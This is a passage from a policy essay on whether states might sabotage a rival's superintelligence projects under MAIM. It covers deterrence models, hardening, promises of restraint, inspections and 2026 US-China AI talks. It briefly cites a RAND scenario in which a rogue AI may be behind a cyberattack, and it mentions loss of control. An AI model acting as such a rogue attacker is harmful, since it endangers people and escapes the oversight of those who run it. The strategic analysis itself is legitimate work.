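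Physical attacks might not stop a determined state from building superintelligence. In a simulation of strikes on American and Chinese AI computing power, attacks in the last year before superintelligence never delayed it by more than three years. Both countries were adding computing power so fast that new chips soon replaced many of the lost ones. A government could also give the surviving chips to its best project, and the strikes would not undo improvements in algorithms. A light attack could even backfire if it frightened the government into pooling more computing power than the project would otherwise have had. China would find such a campaign harder than the United States would, because it would have more targets to hit, has less military reach and depends more on imported chips.

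The simulation covers only the loss of hardware and assumes that the defender keeps building at full speed, which private investors might refuse to fund. But other evidence supports its result. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Abecassis reports that the American and Chinese teams in tabletop exercises often sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both sides but never stopped either, although he had seen only a few games.

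However, a laggard may only need to delay the leader. If it is six months behind, a two-year delay would put it well ahead, provided its own projects escaped retaliation. The prospect of overtaking the leader makes sabotage more attractive, but also more provocative, because the leader may see it as a bid for dominance.

### Why a laggard might not wait

Van Evera's theory of windows suggests a further danger in MAIM, because the laggard's ability to sabotage the leader is likely to fade. The leader can repair the weaknesses that each attack reveals, spread its work over more sites and use its own AI to improve its defences. Mazarr and his colleagues at RAND argue that a leader that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could block the attack altogether. The laggard would then lose its window of opportunity just as it became vulnerable itself.

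Nuclear deterrence does not normally create this pressure. A state with a secure second strike, meaning that enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate, loses little by waiting to see what its rival does. Under MAIM, a state that is behind and waits for better evidence may no longer be able to act on it.

Suppose the laggard thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the leader is bidding for dominance, and that successful sabotage of a real bid would be worth 10. Sabotage costs the laggard 3, including the likely retaliation, and today it would work with probability 0.8. Attacking now is worth

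0.4 × 0.8 × 10 − 3 = 0.2.

If the laggard waits a year, it will know whether its fear was justified, and it can attack only if it was. If sabotage would still work with probability 0.8, waiting is worth

0.4 × (0.8 × 10 − 3) = 2,

so the laggard waits. But if the chance of success has meanwhile fallen to 0.3, sabotage would gain 3 and cost 3, and waiting is worth nothing. The laggard attacks now, even though it thinks the leader is probably not making a bid at all.

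A laggard whose ability to sabotage is fading also has reason to skip rungs on the ladder. Working up slowly from small cyberattacks gives both sides time to negotiate, but it also gives the leader time to repair its defences. The leader has reason to hide its progress until nobody can stop it, as rising states did in Van Evera's cases, which makes Arnold's problem worse. Rendall and colleagues also warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had covertly compromised its systems, so both sides could go to war expecting to win.

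Hendrycks and Khoja accept part of this. They say a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. They propose keeping AI projects vulnerable so that laggards keep that hope. This makes sense under window theory, since a laggard whose threat will still work next year has less reason to carry it out today. But the leader would have to stay exposed during the months when its AI is giving it new ways to protect itself.

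Nuclear weapons could make the laggard more patient, but only if its government trusts them to survive whatever the rival's AI can do. The danger is greatest when that government loses faith in sabotage and in its nuclear forces at about the same time.

### How likely sabotage is

Delaney has put numbers on the case for MAIM, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose its government or its great-power status if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If it does that, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives

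0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

Delaney describes this as a 25% chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. But his second factor already includes the six-month delay, and the first two factors alone give 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. So on his numbers there is a 42% chance of attacks that cause such a delay, and a 25% chance that the United States also backs down. In the other 17% of that 42%, it refuses, and either continues under attack or escalates. The calculation leaves out the outcome MAIM's supporters would like best, in which the threat alone stops the leader.

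The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in its three factors, each of which is one researcher's judgement. Lowering all three by ten percentage points gives 15%, and raising them by ten gives 39%.

Delaney's 42% chance of damaging attacks is consistent with Burdette and Demelash's view that war is unlikely, because most sabotage need not lead to war. The 42% covers everything from cyberattacks to more violent options, which Delaney thinks are much less likely. If, for illustration, one such campaign in ten ended in war, the chance of war from these attacks would be about 4%.

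Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) place Hendrycks and his co-authors among those who think preventive conflict most likely, and Burdette and his co-authors among those who think it least likely.

Recorded attacks on data centres are little help in judging whether threatened sabotage would stop the leader or start a war. Iran's bombing of Amazon's sites shows that a state will hit data centres during a war, but it looks like an attack on American business in the Gulf. There is no public sign that Iran meant to slow American AI research, and no public record of any other attack on a data centre with that aim. Covert sabotage might leave no public record, so the lack of one is only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

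Abecassis asked in 2025 why states that supposedly feared a rival's AI had not gone beyond measures such as export controls. One reason may be that China does not yet hold the belief described in Delaney's first step. According to Mazarr, most reports find that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not expect a sudden, profound disadvantage.

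## How to reduce the incentive to attack

Chinese experts could stop seeing the competition as gradual if the American lead grew quickly, so what either government does before then matters. A useful measure must change at least one of RAND's four variables: how large a shift in power the lagging state expects, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose, and whether conflict seems inevitable. Some measures improve one variable but worsen another. Protecting data centres against attack clearly does this, and strategists disagree sharply about it.

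### Whether to harden AI projects

Burdette and Demelash favour hardening, which means making AI infrastructure difficult to sabotage or destroy, for example by burying or dispersing it, so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) base a strategy on this idea in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. The name echoes nuclear planning, in which a force that can ride out a first strike does not need to fire first. To avoid disaster however the technology develops, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. The strategy does not aim to win the race to AGI or to slow it.

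Mazarr lists practical steps: hiding and dispersing parts of the AI infrastructure, defending it against physical and cyber attack, hardening likely targets and keeping spare capacity. He thinks MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. In his view, the Cold War never became a direct war between the superpowers because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on each side being ready to strike first.

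MAIM's proponents want AI projects to stay vulnerable so that a state that is behind can safely wait, and they think large-scale hardening is impractical. They say burying data centres would take three to five times as long as building ordinary ones and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The delay may matter more than the cost. If an ordinary site takes two years to build, a buried one would take six to ten, and the leader would have to keep working in exposed sites in the meantime.

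That gives the laggard a window of opportunity with a visible closing date. In the previous section's example, the laggard waited if its chance of successful sabotage would stay at 0.8, but attacked at once, for a gain of only 0.2, if that chance was about to fall to 0.3. Burying exposed sites could cause just such a fall. Once the leader has buried them, though, and with the other numbers unchanged, attacking is worth

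0.4 × 0.3 × 10 − 3 = −1.8,

so the laggard leaves them alone. Moving from exposed to buried sites is more dangerous than having either.

Reducing the chance of successful sabotage gradually would help. If it fell only to 0.55 in the first year, waiting would still be worth 0.4 × (0.55 × 10 − 3) = 1 to the laggard, which would have time to learn the truth. A leader could also begin with protections that take effect quickly and that a rival is unlikely to anticipate, such as keeping copies of trained models in several places. Underground construction, by contrast, is slow and visible to satellites.

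If the leader really is bidding for dominance, leaving its projects exposed only postpones the attack, since the laggard will strike once it is sure of the bid. MAIM's proponents hope that this prospect will deter the leader from making one. Hendrycks and Khoja also defend the threat as fair, because they regard the pursuit of total dominance as the coercive act and sabotage as a proportionate response. Even if they are right, few governments would leave a vital project open to attack for the sake of fairness. It is also hard to keep a project open to a rival's saboteurs but closed to thieves, which matters because MAIM's proponents want to keep dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists.

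Some hardening therefore seems likely whatever strategists recommend, and the leader's main choice is how fast and how visibly to do it. If the laggard's officials began to talk of a deadline, or its intelligence services rushed to get into the leader's networks, that would suggest hardening was provoking the attack it was meant to prevent. MAIM's alternative would be failing if the leader quietly moved its most important work to protected sites.

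### What the laggard can do for itself

Frelinger and Mueller address their strategy to the United States, but a state that is falling behind could also use the second half of it. China or Russia could adopt the protections that Fearon describes for nuclear forces, which would reduce the expected shift in power.

An American government worried about preventive attack should therefore want its rivals' nuclear forces to remain able to survive an attack. Few politicians would want to say this, but there is a precedent. Patell and Guest point out that the United States at times designed its own nuclear forces for stability, even though this somewhat reduced its ability to win a nuclear war against the Soviet Union.

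A laggard that lost confidence in these protections might prepare to launch its missiles at the first warning of an attack. That would add the risk of a pre-emptive attack to the risk of a preventive one. Missiles on higher alert would be an early sign that the laggard no longer expected its forces to survive an attack.

### Promises of restraint

The leader could also try to persuade the laggard that it can live safely beside a much stronger rival. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could credibly promise not to "trample" another country, by which they mean using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten its survival.

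Two classes of measure might reduce the incentive to attack: costly signals and foreclosure guarantees. Costly signals expose a government to losses that show what it intends or change what it will later want to do. For example, Washington could publicly vow to respect its rivals' sovereignty, so that breaking the vow would damage its reputation. Foreclosure guarantees go further by making it difficult or impossible to violate rivals' sovereignty, even for a later government that wants to.

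Signals face what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem: a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a state that has become dominant. The first section's invented dispute was worth 1 today and 9 over the future, and the leader, once strong, could secure 7.1 of that 9. Suppose it promises an even split, 4.5 each. Breaking the promise would gain it

7.1 − 4.5 = 2.6,

so the penalty would have to be above 2.6, more than twice what the two states are disputing today.

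Damage to reputation may not be a large enough penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a state that has been dominated may not get that chance. Intentions can also change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. Beijing might trust one president and doubt the next, or expect any government to become more aggressive once dominance was within reach.

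The laggard does not have to trust the promise fully. In the example, fighting is worth 4 to the laggard, while waiting is worth 2.9 if it does not believe the promise at all and 5.5 if it believes it completely. The laggard will wait if it thinks there is more than about a 42% chance that the leader will keep its word, so it may wait even if it thinks the leader will probably cheat.

Patell and Guest make the same point without the numbers. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain one, or that it would use one against others. Each doubt reduces how much reassurance the rival needs. If the rival expects to catch up eventually, it needs the promise to hold only until then.

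Their nearer-term measures include diplomacy, hardware mechanisms to avoid building AIs with certain capabilities, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI should behave. They also suggest changes within government to personnel, the internal use of AI and the power to go to war. Beijing would find many of these hard to observe. The measures that might reassure it most, such as escrow arrangements, active shields and AI systems that automatically degrade, are the most speculative, partly because they depend on technology that does not yet exist.

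A promise would have to cover companies as well as the armed forces. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a sign of American state power, so they would be unlikely to see a leading company's superintelligence as a private matter.

Patell and Guest concede that their measures would probably not be enough for a rival that was sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and that it wanted to use that advantage for trampling. Such a rival would also have the strongest reason to attack. Promises of restraint are therefore most useful early, while the rival still has doubts. The promises would be failing if a new administration dropped the safeguards, or if Washington used a new AI capability to coerce a weaker country, because other governments would notice.

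### Inspections and shared information

Transparency addresses the first of Fearon's two causes of war, hidden information. It helps much less with the second, the commitment problem, because inspectors can report what a data centre is doing today but not what the host government will want in five years.

Inspection can still prevent a mistaken attack. In the hardening example, the laggard attacked even though it saw a 0.6 chance that the leader was not bidding for dominance. If the leader was not, an inspection before it buried its sites would probably have prevented the attack, but if it was, the inspection would have confirmed the bid and given the laggard a list of targets. Inspectors might also discover that the sites would soon be out of reach, which the laggard might not have known.

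An innocent leading state therefore has a reason to invite inspectors. Refusing them looks suspicious but doesn't prove guilt, since the state may want to protect trade secrets or the details of its defences. Openness is safest while the gap between the two states is small, because what it reveals is then likely to reassure the state that is behind.

Inspectors could verify a cap on computing power more easily than a ban on intelligence recursion, though the cap would restrain AI development less as algorithms improved.

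Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends an easier first step, regular meetings in which government experts share research on assessing and reducing the risks of AI models. Neither side would have to trade concessions. Red lines and limits on releasing models might come later, once the two sides had rebuilt some trust. This approach suits the present level of mistrust, but it could be too slow if AI progress sped up sharply. It would be a bad sign if either side missed meetings or refused to discuss its newest models.

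### Restraint by both sides

The leading and lagging states could promise not to attack each other's AI projects, or they could agree to limit the projects. Mazarr wants the first kind of agreement, in which the United States and China would formally commit not to pre-empt each other's AI progress and Washington would adopt this as official doctrine. He does not expect the pledges to remove all fear, but thinks they could support further cooperation, for instance to stop terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons.

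A pledge is easy to make, and a government that believed its survival was at stake would probably break it. Mazarr is more hopeful, partly because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment lets one state dominate. If he is right, the temptation to attack will be weak and a pledge may be enough. But if an intelligence recursion produces a sudden lead, the temptation will be strongest and a pledge will be least likely to hold. Mazarr accepts that a single profound threshold could change his assessment.

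Limits on development would do more, because they make the shift in power smaller or slower. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. For such a deal to hold without outside enforcement, each state must prefer joint restraint to racing ahead while the other holds back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning alone is worth 10, joint restraint is worth 6 to each state, and a race can end in a disaster worth 0, through war or loss of control. Racing past a restrained rival is then worse than joint restraint only if the chance of disaster is above 0.4, so a government that put the chance at 0.1 would want to cheat.

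Whether rival states agree to limit AI depends heavily on how dangerous their leaders think it is, and also on how far apart the states are in developing it. An essay in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because cooperation can help both powers reach transformative AI at about the same time and preserve the balance of power. When the gap is wide, the state behind may reject a limit that freezes its disadvantage, and the state ahead may reject one that lets its rival catch up. Hidden data centres or unexplained chip purchases would suggest that one side had stopped complying with an agreement.

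### What the United States and China have agreed

Washington and Beijing have not announced any limit on AI development or any pledge to leave each other's AI projects alone, but they have begun to talk. After their leaders' May summit, they held a first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to hold another round by November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to government statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

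US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But the governments have not said publicly who will staff the incident channel or what will happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is also unclear whether the November round took place.

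Xi and President Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). At the summit, Trump also opposed global AI rules, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. They are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

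The pledge on human involvement would do little to stop a preventive attack, because human leaders would order one deliberately. The incident channel could be more useful. In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, participants could not tell whether China or a rogue AI was behind a cyberattack, and a quick message from Beijing might have helped. A guilty government would deny responsibility too, so the message would need to include evidence.

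American chip policy, by contrast, adds to China's incentive to attack. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making its own. Such controls may lengthen the American lead, but they also weaken China's hope of catching up, which is one of its best reasons to wait.

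| Measure | Effect on the laggard's calculation | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening the leader's AI projects | An attack is less likely to work | The laggard attacks before the work is finished |
| Leaving the projects vulnerable | The laggard can afford to wait | The leader's defences improve anyway, or thieves get in |
| Protecting the laggard's nuclear forces | The expected shift in power is smaller | The laggard loses confidence and puts its missiles on higher alert |
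| Promises of restraint by the leader | Living with a stronger rival looks safer | The leader or a later government breaks the promise |
| Inspections | Exaggerated fears shrink | Inspectors confirm a real fear and reveal targets |
| A mutual pledge not to attack AI projects | Conflict looks less inevitable | A state breaks it when its survival seems at stake |
| Joint limits on AI development | The shift is smaller or slower | One side cheats, or the gap grows too wide for a deal |
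| An incident channel | The laggard is less likely to blame the wrong state | Nobody uses it, or nobody believes the message |
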